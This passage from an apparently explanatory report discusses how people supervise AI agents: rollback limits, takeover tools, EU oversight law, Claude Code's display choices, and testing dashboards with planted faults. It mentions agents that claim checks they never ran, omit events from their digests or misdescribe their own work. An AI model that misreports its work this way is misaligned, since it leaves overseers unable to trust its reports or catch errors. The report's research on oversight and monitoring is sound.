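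*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a fuller kind of rollback, which returns to the checkpoint and also runs a compensating action for each effect that has already happened. Compensation is weaker than restoration. If the company asks 150 customers to return a duplicate refund, some will refuse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

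Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever restores it can write it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even an exact rollback can erase work that someone did after the agent acted. In some tests, a person made a legitimate change to a file after the agent had edited it, and restoring the saved copy removed both changes. Deleting a database table that the agent had created could likewise erase a row someone had added since. Merging the versions worked when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes still needed a decision. These were small tests on made-up data, so they show how a rollback can fail but not how often.

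Teams should also test any undo method they plan to offer. The documented undo for one tool that saves code changes failed to restore a merge in progress. Reversibility labels can't replace this testing. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools by how reversible their effects are, but when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals.

### Taking over and resetting in two research tools

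*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how users can interrupt or take over from the web agent whose traces appeared earlier. They can pause the agent at any time, change its upcoming steps, or start using its browser themselves, which makes the agent give up control immediately. The interface then tells them that they are in control and asks them to tell the agent about any changes. They send a message to resume.

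The dashboard should log an operator's corrections and pass them to the agent. Asking users to report their own changes is reasonable for a pizza order, but an operator who has just corrected 40 billing records will forget some of them.

The user study appears to cover the same 12 people and sessions as the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. People took over to work around slowness and errors. Four of them wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. Three were disappointed that the agent had not incorporated their changes to the plan.

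Mozannar and colleagues also tested the agent with a simulated user, a language model given a human-written plan for each task. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the simulated user raised the success rate from 30.3% to 51.9%. But in 18% of tasks it gave the final answer itself because the agent had none. Much of the gain may therefore come from the simulated user taking over the task rather than steering the agent.

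AGDebugger, a tool for developers, offers the rerun that those four participants wanted. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool, which is built for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. The software saves every agent's state before each message. A developer can pause the run, step through one message at a time, edit an earlier message and restart from there. The original run stays on screen next to the new one, so the developer can compare them.

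AGDebugger restores an agent's state only approximately. For a web-browsing agent, it saves the page's address and scroll position but not the programs running on the page. Epperson and colleagues acknowledge that a reset cannot unsend an email.

In the main test, eight people had 30 minutes to repair a failed run, using a list of its known errors. They rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5, but only two of them got the agents to the right answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Of the 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions. Several participants couldn't tell whether an edit had made any difference. This part of the study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether more people succeeded than would have without the tool.

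Finding the right place to restart was probably a large part of the difficulty. In a separate test, six people spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. A dashboard can shorten that search by putting the reset next to the relevant digest line. For example, the line "Entered US dollars for 1,300 records" could have the option "Return to just before the first of these" beside it.

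### Options by consequence and time left

A stop control should always be in the same place. The other options depend on the situation, and the least destructive one that would end the harm should come first. Each option needs a line stating what it will do, what the operator will lose and how long it will remain available.

The time limit has to allow for how long the recovery takes. If a restore takes 40 minutes and must finish by the time its checkpoint expires at noon, the screen should give 11:20 as the latest start time. After that, the option should stay on the screen with the reason it is no longer available, so that an operator who remembers it doesn't waste time looking for it.

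Approval requests need the same treatment, whatever prompted them. When Magentic-UI's software judges an action to be irreversible or risky, it asks the user to approve or reject it, and four of the 12 participants wanted a third choice. A plain "no" to the billing agent would leave it unclear whether the agent should give up, try another method or fix the records and ask again. The request could offer these answers instead:

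- Switch now.
- Switch, but hold the bills of the 1,300 customers whose currency is a guess.
- Correct the records first, then ask again.
- Cancel the switch and leave both databases as they are.

The operator should also be able to ask a question before choosing.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements all apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

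The stop procedure has to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", so a button that only cuts the agent off isn't enough. The billing run is in a safe state between batches, but not halfway through the switch, when payments are going to one database and invoices are coming from the other. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". That supports showing the consequences next to each option, though neither passage prescribes a screen layout.

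These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. High-risk systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

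The listed uses include some in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in those sectors is high-risk. A system that migrates billing records probably isn't, but requiring a safe state is still a good design rule for it.

### The billing migration before and after the switch

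Before the switch, the billing run meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. The snapshot holds the earlier state, the operator can restore it without help, and no customer has used the new database. But the software must restore only the new database, because the old one has been taking payments all night and returning it to the snapshot would erase them.

Suppose the operator approves the switch at 9:00 and notices the guessed currencies at 11:00. By then, customers have made 340 payments that are recorded only in the new database, and 90 of the 1,300 customers with a guessed currency have received bills in dollars.

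| | Before the switch | Two hours after it |
|---|---|---|
| Database in use | Old | New |
| Payments at risk in a restore | None, if it leaves the old database alone | 340 |
| Effects outside the company | None | 90 bills in a guessed currency |
| Cost of restoring the snapshot | The night's copying, about $38 to repeat | The copying and the 340 payments |
| Least destructive remedy | Correct the records, then switch | Hold the affected bills and correct the records in place |

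Before the switch, the recovery panel should read:

> Customers are still using the old database. You have no deadline. If you choose **Correct first**, the agent looks for the 1,300 currencies, copies the 212 missing records and asks you again. This costs up to $22. **Start over** deletes everything the agent copied but does not touch the old database or any payments. If you choose **Switch now**, customers start to get bills from the new database. After that, starting over would erase their new payments.

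At 11:00, the same panel needs different text:

> Customers have been using the new database since 9:00, and it holds 340 payments that exist nowhere else. You can hold bills for 1,300 customers to prevent more bills in a guessed currency; all other billing will continue. You can also copy the 212 missing customers from the old database; they cannot pay until you do. If you go back to the old database, the 340 payments will be copied there first, and all billing will stop for about 40 minutes. You can no longer start over, because that would erase the 340 payments. You cannot undo the 90 bills already sent in US dollars.

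Once the operator chooses the hold, the screen reports what happened:

> Bills to 1,300 customers stopped at 11:04. Payments are still running, and so are bills to all other customers. Six more bills went out before the hold took effect, and you cannot undo those. Ninety-six customers may need a corrected bill.

Switching back to the old database gets harder as new payments accumulate. At 170 new payments an hour, a fault that the operator finds at 5:00 p.m. leaves 1,360 payments to move, compared with 340 if the operator finds it at 11:00 a.m. The team can avoid moving them by having the software write each new payment to both databases for the first week.

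The bills need a different precaution, because a second database can't recall an email that has already been sent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding external actions in a queue for review reduced irreversible mistakes. If the new system had held its first bills until noon, the operator could have deleted all 96 from the queue.

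## What agent products show by default

The billing screen can have a line about currencies because its designers know what the migration involves. The maker of a general agent product doesn't know whether the next job will involve a database, a website or a broken server, so the default view has to rely on what every run has, such as a status, a question for the user or a count of actions.

Claude Code has two default views. One is the session, a terminal conversation that shows the agent's work as it happens. The other, described in Anthropic's *Agent view*, lists all the sessions a person has left running in the background. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares the display of Qwen Code, a similar coding agent, with Claude Code's. Microsoft's *Operations Hub* explains the dashboard for Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents in running software. GitLab, a platform for software projects,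 has a governance dashboard in beta that covers GitLab's own agents and outside ones such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

The Claude Code rows below describe the product as of November 2026.

| View | Visible at once | One step away | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, session | The agent's messages, with tool results collapsed | The full transcript, or the output behind one collapsed line | The person who gave the task |
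| Claude Code, agent view | One line per session, with those that need the person near the top | The session's latest question or result | A person who gave several tasks |
| Qwen Code, session | Tool output in detail | A compact version, which stays on until the user changes it back | The person who gave the task |
| Azure SRE Agent, Operations Hub | Connected data sources, a chart of the past week, a count of items waiting for input, system health | Tabs with time saved, incidents resolved and success rates | The team that runs the agent |
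| GitLab, governance dashboard | Totals for active agents, sessions and tool calls over the past 7 or 30 days | One session's prompt, tools, model and project | Auditors and risk owners |

On the morning after the billing migration, agent view would list the run under "Needs input" with a one-line question about the switch. The Operations Hub would add one to its count of pending actions, and GitLab would show one more session and several hundred more tool calls. None of the five default views has a fixed place for the agent's assumptions.

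GitLab's readers may not need it, since an auditor mostly wants to know who ran which agent on which project. GitLab receives Cursor and Codex sessions only every 30 minutes, which is too slow for stopping an agent but fast enough for an audit. The Operations Hub's readers also have to act, which is harder to support. Its count of pending actions combines approvals, questions and commands waiting to run, so a reader can't tell from the number whether any of them is urgent.

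Agent view comes closest to an operator's screen. A small model writes each line when the agent finishes a turn, and pressing the space bar opens a panel with the full question or result. The operator can answer a question there, but has to open the session to answer a permission prompt. The extra step is sensible, because Claude posts a short recap of what happened in the meantime when the session opens, and the operator gets some history before approving anything. But the agent is describing its own work, and a recap from the billing agent could easily read "Standardized missing fields."

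### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, Claude Code stopped listing the files it read and the patterns it searched for. Users saw "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern" instead. The collapsed lines appear in Anthropic's changelog by January 27. In February, users' complaints reached Hacker News, where Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied.

Cherny's main reason for the new display was that runs had become much longer. When Claude Code first came out, he wrote, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained of too much output. Terminals also limit designers because they have one font size and limited space, and some are slow to draw text. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

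The users who objected had lost details they found useful. One had often spotted Claude reading the wrong files and interrupted to give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another, a chief technology officer, worked in a large codebase where files with "payment" in their names could belong to unrelated parts of the business, and wanted to see in the first three seconds that Claude was looking in the right place before moving on to another session. A third asked what use it was to know that Claude had read two files.

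The strongest complaint came from a user who relies on a screen reader, which speaks every line of the terminal aloud in order, so the user can't glance at the output or skip past a block of text. The old display was usable because it showed file names without file contents. The new one offered either almost no information or far too much.

Some users wanted even less detail. One asked for an option to hide all the code and keep only summaries, plans, decisions and questions.

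Anthropic kept the short counts as the default and changed what "verbose mode" did. The mode now showed file names without the agent's reasoning and other low-level output, and a keyboard shortcut opened the rest. Cherny acknowledged that the first design had "missed the mark for a subset of our users" but didn't want to add a very specific setting. Because the mode kept its old name, people kept replying that they didn't want verbose mode, and Cherny kept explaining that it now did what they were asking for. One commenter suggested renaming it, which would probably have prevented much of the argument.

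Cherny's case for hiding output is good, but it is weaker for file names. Three names add a few words to a line and can change what the user does next, while a count shows only that the agent is busy. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, a three-second glance at the names costs five cents. If the agent starts in the wrong place once in 20 runs, and each of those runs wastes ten minutes of the user's time, a glance that always catches the mistake saves 50 cents a run on average. Cherny's argument is stronger for a run that reads 300 files, since a full list would be useless to most people. A display could print the names up to some limit and give their folder instead beyond that, as in "Read 40 files, all in billing/refunds".

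#### What Claude Code does now

Since February 17, the collapsed line has shown the current file or search pattern while the agent is working. This helps the officer with the three-second check but does little for someone who was away. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial patch available in June, the names disappeared again once the line collapsed. The patch restores them, and for more than three files it shows the last file's name and the number of others.

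Another developer built a separate viewer for the session logs that Claude Code stores on the user's computer. Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for agents, quotes the developer as wanting "full observability without the noise".

By November 2026, users of Claude Code's newer fullscreen display could click a collapsed result to see its output, according to Anthropic's documentation. Instead of the default view, they could also choose one that showed only their last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls and the final response. *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation, lists three starting views called default, verbose and focus.

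Anthropic also hides the agent's reasoning by default, with a setting to bring back summaries of it. Cherny said this is because most people don't look at the reasoning and leaving out the summaries makes the product respond faster. Some users in the file-name dispute did read it, and had caught wrong assumptions or noticed Claude planning to check something and then not checking it. In the billing run, hiding the reasoning could hide the only place where the agent admitted that the dollar amounts were a guess.

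The closest thing to a line for assumptions is the "You should know" feature documented in Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. A second agent periodically rereads the conversation and looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff that Claude made without mentioning it. If it finds something, a short note appears above the input box. This could plausibly catch the guessed currencies, but the second agent uses the same model as the session and has no tools to check anything, and the feature is off by default.

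### How developers supervise agents

Commenters on Hacker News are mostly people who care enough to write, so the dispute can't show how many users read file names. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give a better idea of ordinary habits. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them several times a week or more. They found four forms of oversight:

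- **Control in advance.** Developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Planning together.** Developer and agent agree on a plan and split the work into small pieces. One developer wrote the central piece of code when the agent kept missing the point.
- **Live monitoring.** Developers watch the agent work and step in if needed.
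- **Review afterwards.** They read the code, run tests and ask for corrections.

Live monitoring was rare. Most participants never looked for the agent's reasoning, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This supports Cherny's claim that most people don't read the details. However, the developers had mostly given their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

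The interviews support the three-second check as well. Two developers said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable. One of them would stop the run, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting wastes the time already spent on the run, so it is better to catch a mistake after three seconds than after an hour.

When reviewing finished work, developers used four shortcuts, and each could hide the currency problem:

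1. They treated the plan as an account of what the agent had done. If the billing agent had planned to check the currencies and then dropped the step, the plan would still list it.
2. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. All of the billing checks pass, but they only count rows.
3. They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations and its summaries of changes. "Currency set to USD" looks fine at a glance.
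4. They trusted the agent most where they knew least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said the code "looked legit".

One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers can catch a random error, but both agents might make the same assumption, such as choosing dollars when a currency field is blank.

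Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, which seems fair. A default view should therefore assume people will use them, and should make them less dangerous. For example, showing what each check covered helps someone who relies on test results.

#### Four engineers and a spreadsheet

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use Cline, a coding agent that showed nearly everything. The engineers' experience ranged from under a year to over ten years. They asked Cline for a script that would find an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet, copy some columns and build a new workbook. They had no time limit.

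All four engineers paid attention while planning with the agent, Cline. Three read back through the conversation carefully, and the fourth skimmed it. Once Cline started writing and running code, two looked around the room instead of at the laptop. Two were quick to ask for the next step while a lot of new text was still on the screen.

At the end, they mainly checked whether the workbook looked right. One of the four found inconsistencies and fixed them by giving clearer instructions. But in a survey afterwards, with the code out of sight, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

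The question about the number of functions is a weak test, because an engineer can supervise a spreadsheet script well without counting its functions. The study also had only four people, one short task and no second display for comparison. It is reasonable evidence that people stop reading when an agent produces a lot of text, but it can't show that they would have read a shorter version, or that a line like "Read 3 files" would have held their attention better.

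Catalan and colleagues suggest diagrams, speech and "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can rely on the AI's answer. Before the billing switch, for instance, the screen could ask the operator which currencies the customers use, and only then show that the agent had entered dollars for 1,300 of them. Asking such a question before every file edit would be tiresome, but it would be reasonable before a step that sends real bills.

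### One default, a setting or detail that follows risk

A maker can show everyone the same view, let each user choose, or show more detail when more is at stake.

The case for a single default is that many people will never use anything else. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had hardly touched the agent's configuration and worked in its default mode. A single view is also easier to test, and a colleague who takes over a run will know where to look. But a view designed for most users can be unusable for others, as the screen-reader user found. Cherny also expects to hide more as models improve and runs become more correct on average. That is safe only if the error rate falls faster than the damage per error rises, and an error can do more damage when an agent works alone for days than when it works for 30 seconds.

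A setting solves the screen-reader user's problem with little effort, which is a strong argument for having one. It is less useful for helping people catch more errors. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, letting people choose how much the automation revealed did not make them use it more accurately. Users also have to find the setting, and the confusion over verbose mode shows that they may not recognize it when someone points it out.

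People's needs also vary by task. One developer in the interviews let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of serious software. Many people do both kinds of work, but Claude Code's quieter view stays on across sessions. Someone who turns it on for Monday's prototype will still have it on for Tuesday's billing migration unless they remember to turn it off. Saving the setting per project or task would avoid this.

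Showing more detail for riskier actions fits these habits better, and part of the mechanism for doing so exists. In interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic has a classifier judge the agent's actions by default. Those judgments could also be used to set how much detail the screen shows. But the classifier would sometimes be wrong, and a dangerous action it misjudged as harmless would escape both the classifier's check and the more detailed display.

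A more basic problem is that harmless actions can lead to serious mistakes. Reading a file is about the safest thing an agent does, yet reading the wrong one can send the whole run in the wrong direction. Entering dollars was low-risk when the billing agent did it, because nobody was using the new database and the operator could restore the snapshot. A display that judged each action separately would have kept the guess collapsed all night. It would be better for the screen to wait until the agent asks for permission to make the switch, then show every earlier guess and skipped record that the switch would make hard to undo.

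A maker can use different policies for different kinds of information on the screen. Guesses, failed checks, skipped items and irreversible steps can have lines that users can't turn off. Users can choose how much routine activity they see and in what form, including file names as plain text for a screen reader. The screen can bring old items back to the top based on their risk. This design takes more work to build than a single default, and although the cases above support it, it hasn't been tested. It would also have given both sides of the file-name dispute most of what they wanted, since the screen would stay uncluttered during long runs and anyone who needed the names could keep them.

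## Testing whether operators catch what matters

A team can test a dashboard by putting a known fault into a run and checking whether operators catch it before they approve the result. Satisfaction ratings, review times and click counts are easier to collect, but a dashboard can do well on all three while operators miss serious errors.

A dashboard that makes operators check more also gives them more work. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so an improved dashboard could lower satisfaction. Short review times are ambiguous, because an operator may have found the evidence sooner or not looked at it.

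In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers checked a coding agent's work, some of which had a hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Making the fix explains part of that gap, but a team that treated shorter reviews as better would have tended to favor the unsuccessful ones. The programmers also spent 62% of their time without typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, and a click counter would have recorded that time as inactivity.

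### Five measures of supervision

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Faulty runs that the operator rejects for the right reason, divided by all faulty runs |
| False rejection rate | Sound runs that the operator rejects, divided by all sound runs |
| Time to detection | Time from when the operator could first have seen the fault until they name it |
| Intervention quality | Whether the operator's action stopped the harm, in time, without avoidable loss |
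| Confidence gap | Average confidence in correct judgments minus average confidence in wrong ones |

The reason for a rejection matters because a suspicious operator will reject some faulty runs by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer names the rule the faulty item broke. An operator who rejects the billing migration because $38 seems expensive has not caught the currency problem.

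The first two rates should be reported together, because an operator who refuses everything catches every fault. Yan therefore reported both the share of unrequested actions that people blocked and the share of required actions that went through, without merging them into one score.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell faulty work from sound work from the general readiness to object. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies it to people looking for hazards in images, with these formulas:

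d′ = Z(detection rate) − Z(false rejection rate)

β = exp(−0.5 × (Z(detection rate) + Z(false rejection rate)) × d′)

Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling the two apart. β is above 1 when the person is reluctant to object and below 1 when they object readily. Since Z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the researchers replaced those rates with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

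Suppose operators catch 50% of faults and reject 10% of sound runs with an old screen, and catch 65% and reject 20% with a new one. They catch more faults with the new screen because they are readier to object (β falls from 2.3 to 1.3), not because they are better at recognizing faults (d′ is 1.28 with the old screen and 1.23 with the new one).

That can still be worthwhile. If one run in 100 is faulty, a miss costs $20,000, and a false rejection costs $50, then the expected loss per 100 runs falls from $10,495 to $7,990. But the team might have got the same result by telling operators to be more suspicious.

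Average time to detection is misleading when it covers only the faults operators caught, because a screen that exposes only obvious faults will have a short average. A better measure is the share of all faults that operators caught before a deadline, such as the billing switch.

A simple score for intervention quality gives one point each for stopping the harm, acting in time and preserving sound work. An operator who notices the guessed currencies and restores the snapshot prevents the wrong bills but also discards 46,488 records without guessed currencies. An operator who instead has the agent correct only the 1,300 affected records earns all three points.

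According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a person's ability to intervene depends on factors including authority, skill, willingness and situation awareness. The intervention also has to be available and suitable, at an acceptable effort and cost. When a score is low, testers should record which of these was missing, because a better digest won't help an operator who lacks permission to pause the agent.

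### Planting the faults

A test needs several kinds of fault, since a screen can be good at exposing one and useless for another.

| Fault | Example in a billing run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | A count check fails and stays failed | Whether operators act on a clear signal |
| Plausible defect with no signal | The agent enters dollars for 1,300 records and every check passes | Whether operators question work that looks normal |
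| Omitted event | The agent deletes 40 customers as duplicates, and the digest doesn't mention it | Whether operators can find something the digest leaves out |
| False outcome claim | The digest reports a full comparison with the old database, but none took place | Whether operators open the evidence |

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark for whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent didn't bring to the user's attention. These include assumptions the agent made when its instructions were incomplete and departures from instructions it did have. A billing test could have the agent assume that amounts are in dollars when no currency is specified, and copy closed accounts after the operator told it not to.

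The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect real runs with complete logs, and have someone who knows the job read each log in full. Some will contain real faults, and a participant who finds one that the testers missed would otherwise count as making a false rejection.
2. Make a faulty copy of each sound run by changing the log, then let the usual software write the digest from it. For a false outcome claim, change the digest instead. If the testers write every digest by hand, they are testing their own writing.
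3. Assign views to participants at random.
4. Balance the runs so that each one appears equally often in each view, and show nobody both versions of the same run. Otherwise an easy set of faults can make one view look better.
5. Include long stretches with no fault.
6. For each run, record the decision, the reason, the time and the operator's confidence before revealing the answer.

Without long stretches that contain no faults, participants stay more alert than they would in ordinary use. These stretches are the easiest part of a test to skip because they take participants' time and produce no detections. Testers can fairly tell participants that some runs may contain faults, as long as they don't say how many.

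Participants should include the least experienced people who will use the dashboard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### An experiment on lapses people don't notice

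*Looks Fine to Me* followed the 12 interviews mentioned earlier with a study designed to observe such lapses directly. Each of the 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that passed the supplied checks despite a silent defect, and one with a visible failure. The researchers varied the order and told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee that a program met every requirement.

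In one task, the agent's billing code was supposed to subtract refunds from a gym member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants easily handled the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

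The researchers also traced what participants did before handing over each program. The 43 failures break down as follows:

- In 6, the participant ran only the required check.
- In 23, they checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it.
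- In 4, they recognized the defect but didn't fix it.

Most of the people who missed a defect had done some checking, which helps explain why they felt confident. In 29 of the 43 failures, they never examined a specific risk. A dashboard test should record whether each item the operator opened could have exposed the fault, because just counting opened items would treat the 23 general checks as supervision.

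After the first round, participants saw how their programs had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognize the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Even after seeing their results, participants were almost as confident as before, with the average falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

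Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. An operator's rating is therefore worth comparing with their own usual rating, not with a colleague's.

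Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a test full of obvious faults will exaggerate how many subtle ones operators catch in ordinary use.

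Two thirds of the programs in this experiment were faulty, so people supervising a mostly reliable agent might well do worse. On the other hand, some participants said the tasks felt low-stakes, and they might have taken more care with their own work. The six defects varied greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%, so the 39% average should not serve as a general estimate of what people catch. The experiment used a single interface, so it can't show which display would have helped.

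### Stopping the review to ask questions

A detection test shows whether an operator missed a fault, but often doesn't show why. The operator may never have seen the relevant fact, or may have seen it without understanding what it meant. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) can distinguish these cases. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes how the experimenter freezes a flight simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the situation. The score measures how well the answers match the true state of the simulation.

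An overnight run is already over when the operator arrives, but the team can freeze the review instead. This works like the 30-second test of the first screen, except that the software blanks the dashboard at a random point in the first minute and the questions cover each level of awareness:

- **Perception:** How many records are missing from the new database?
- **Comprehension:** Could any customer get a wrong bill, and why?
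- **Projection:** What will you still be able to undo an hour after the switch?

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, questions should be relevant, clear and factual, with answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. For a dashboard, testers have to take the right answers from the log. If they mark against the screen instead, an operator who repeats a false line from the digest gets full marks.

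Each freeze has room for only a few questions. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used six yes-or-no questions per trial, because a longer delay could turn the exercise into a test of long-term memory. Someone who guesses on all six has an 11% chance of getting at least five right, so one freeze is weak evidence about any one person.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews and recommended SAGAT as current best practice. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These figures are encouraging, but they measure how often a study found what its researchers had predicted, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that found nothing.

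Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is limited. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 means the questions agree perfectly. Reviews also differ on whether freezing the simulation to ask questions disturbs people's work.

Freezing a live system, as SAGAT requires, is usually impractical. The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays on, asks one question at a time and measures how long the person takes to answer. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. It harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found that SAGAT did either.

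Asking people to rate their own awareness is cheaper still. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the most popular rating scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique:

awareness = understanding − (demands on attention − supply of attention)

This formula does not take into account whether the person is right. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues review found no significant correlation between these ratings and scores on factual questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, so they are likely to miss overconfidence, which a dashboard team most needs to find.

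Another drawback of using SAGAT in planted-fault tests is that its questions give hints. An operator who has just answered a question about missing currencies will look for them in the next run. The team should use different people for the two tests or ask the questions only after the last decision.

### How many faulty cases a test needs

Suppose operators catch 50% of faults with the old view and the team hopes for 65% with the new one. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that improvement if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The standard formula for the number of faulty cases per view is

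n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.50, 0.65 and an average of 0.575, the result is 169.1, or 170 cases per view after rounding up.

| Detection rises from 50% to | Faulty cases needed per view |
|---|---|
| 87% | 24 |
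| 80% | 39 |
| 65% | 170 |
| 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50.8% | About 61,000 |

The last row covers the 0.8-point difference that decided whether a digest was worth using when a missed error would cost $20,000, and no team will run the test for that difference. A planted-fault experiment can reveal that a screen hides an important kind of fault, but it can't prove that a digest is as safe as the full log.

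Realistic tests are also slow. If one run in 20 is faulty and each review takes three minutes, reviewers spend an hour for every faulty case they see. Comparing two views with a total of 340 faulty cases then takes 340 hours, which costs $20,400 at $60 an hour. With faults in half the runs, the same test takes 34 hours. A reasonable compromise is to compare the views using frequent faults, then run a smaller test of the better view with rare ones. This assumes the same view would do better under both conditions, which may not be true.

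#### Why ten judgments by one person are not ten cases

The 170 cases have to be independent. Suppose a careful person judges ten faulty runs in the new view and catches nine, while a careless person judges ten in the old view and catches two. Across these 20 judgments, the new view looks 70 points better, but the entire difference may come from how careful each person was.

When each participant uses only one view, the team can correct for this by multiplying the sample by

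1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of faulty cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With five cases each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. The test then needs 306 cases per view, or 62 people, instead of the 34 people that 170 independent cases would suggest. Having everyone use both views can reduce the number because it compares each person with themselves. Half of the participants should then start with each view, since the first may make them more suspicious in the second.

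The same problem applies to faults. If 100 people judge the same four planted faults, the team learns a lot about those four but little about others. *Beyond Accuracy* allows for this by grouping its errors by item, and Yan's analysis accounts for differences among participants and actions. A team without a statistician can plant more faults and show each one to fewer people.

### Monitoring oversight after release

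In real use, nobody knows how many faults operators miss, so the team can't calculate a detection rate from ordinary records. Mitchell and colleagues propose several substitutes:

- **Review time.** Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they don't get longer when the work becomes more complex.
- **Disagreement.** Operators reject or override the agent less often over time.
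- **Evidence-seeking.** Operators don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- **Planted errors.** The software inserts a known error and records whether the operator catches it.
- **Audits.** A second person re-examines past decisions and compares the agent's summaries with the log.

The first three signs also have harmless explanations. Reviews may get shorter because operators have learned where to look, and rejections may fall because the agent has improved. These signs are most useful for deciding when to plant an error or order an audit.

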